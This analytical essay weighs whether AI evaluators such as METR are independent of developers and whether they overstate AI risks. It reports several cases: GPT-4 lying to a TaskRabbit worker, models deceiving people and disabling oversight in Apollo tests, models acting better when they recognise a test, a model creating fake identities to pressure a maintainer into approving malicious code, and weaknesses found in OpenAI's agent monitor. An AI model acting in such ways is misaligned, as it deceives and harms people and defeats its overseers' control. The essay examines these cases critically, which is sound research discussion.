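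Some sympathisers of the campaigners argue that even accurate findings can make politicians complacent. A politician who is truthfully told that today's model can't cause a particular catastrophe may relax and later regret it, because a more capable model is a few months away. METR's GPT-5 assessment could have had this effect even if every statement in it was correct. But an evaluator who withheld reassuring findings for this reason would soon deserve to be called alarmist.

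New laws have made some of the campaigners' case out of date. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 will require independent yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale under the EU's AI Act. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, but it used export controls, a power that no evaluator has. None of these laws requires an evaluator's approval before a release, so the campaigners' point about the burden of proof still holds.

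Gyges makes a narrower criticism of the arrangement between METR and Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges calls the comparison absurd, because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes. METR is also tiny next to Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. These objections seem right, but they apply mostly to Amodei's comparison, since METR has said it does not claim to audit developers or hold them to account.

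Gyges also predicted that METR's staff would be too close to Anthropic to check it. The November assessment is some evidence against this, because METR publicly criticised the August risk report and drew attention to the redactions.

Anthropic may not have minded the main finding, however. Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building new AI as a leading concern when he called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. An evaluator can therefore warn of serious danger without displeasing the developer. The dropped check on computing power would have been a better test of METR's independence, because the result could have embarrassed Anthropic without advertising its progress.

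In another test, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found some and said so publicly. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. As with the EcoHealth grant, finding a problem and checking that someone has dealt with it are separate tasks.

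### The charge of severity

The most careful argument that researchers exaggerate AI's dangers came from within an evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the institute, criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new compound word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace led another project, which taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim. When Terrace reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his trainers or responding to their prompts.

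Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no comparison condition, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming was. They also described models with words such as "pretend" that assumed what they needed to show. Summerfield and colleagues suggest this could have happened because much of the work came from a small, close-knit group who already believed that very powerful AI was near. Such people may read too much into ambiguous evidence without being dishonest.

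In 2023 METR's predecessor reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. This became one of the best-known anecdotes from AI evaluations, but retellings often left out that the researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and that a person had operated the browser for the model. Although GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, it acted much less independently than it sounded.

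Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that safety tests are often meant to find out whether something can happen at all, and one clear case is enough to show that it can. In late 2024, Apollo Research found that several models would deceive people or disable oversight when told to pursue a goal at all costs. Some occasionally did so without that instruction, so the instruction doesn't fully explain the behavior. These results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, or why.

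Later work has met some of the criticism. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo compared models before and after training meant to discourage covert actions, which is the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also reported that models behaved better when they recognised a test, which made their own result less impressive because it might account for part of the fall.

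Events in 2026 also made the concern seem less far-fetched. During one of the UK institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who was not part of the test, into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Whether the model was scheming or recklessly pursuing a task is still open to dispute.

METR's time horizons have drawn criticism too. In 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. That time also depends on the person. METR found that on some of its tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as programmers who already maintained the code. A model that matches two hours of a contractor's work may therefore be doing what a maintainer could finish in under half an hour.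 METR published this comparison, but many people quote the time horizon without it.

Cotra's essay on METR's November assessment may be a newer example of severity. In the subtitle, Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The argument includes an estimate of how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers.

The estimate assumes that a model's capability depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. If computation used to supply a third of the growth and efficiency two-thirds, efficiency must now supply five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, efficiency must supply three times as much.

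Researchers also need computation for experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up discoveries by the same factor. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the required increase in labour is

$$L = m^{1/\alpha},$$

where m is the increase in the rate of algorithmic progress and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Cotra sets α at one half, which means squaring m. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes m as two to three, so researchers must be four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the guess to about ten.

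The answer depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured well for this purpose. With m at 2.5, an α of 0.7 gives an increase of about 3.7 times, while an α of 0.3 gives about 21 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but says it fits surprisingly well with Anthropic employees' reports that AI made them about 12 times faster.

That agreement is weak support. The reports came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers could think AI was helping them while it slowed them down. A METR researcher nonetheless gave some weight to the kind of self-report that METR had told Anthropic not to trust. We will know by November 2027 whether the extrapolation to superintelligence was right, although Cotra presented it as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

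None of this shows whether concern about AI catastrophe made METR's judgements harsher, because nobody without that concern has judged the same evidence. Summerfield and colleagues come closest, but they criticised published studies and did not rerun them. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is not part of the community worried about AI catastrophe, but it has a large business helping clients use Anthropic's models. If it reached a milder verdict than METR, we would not know whether the reason was its lack of concern or its commercial interest.
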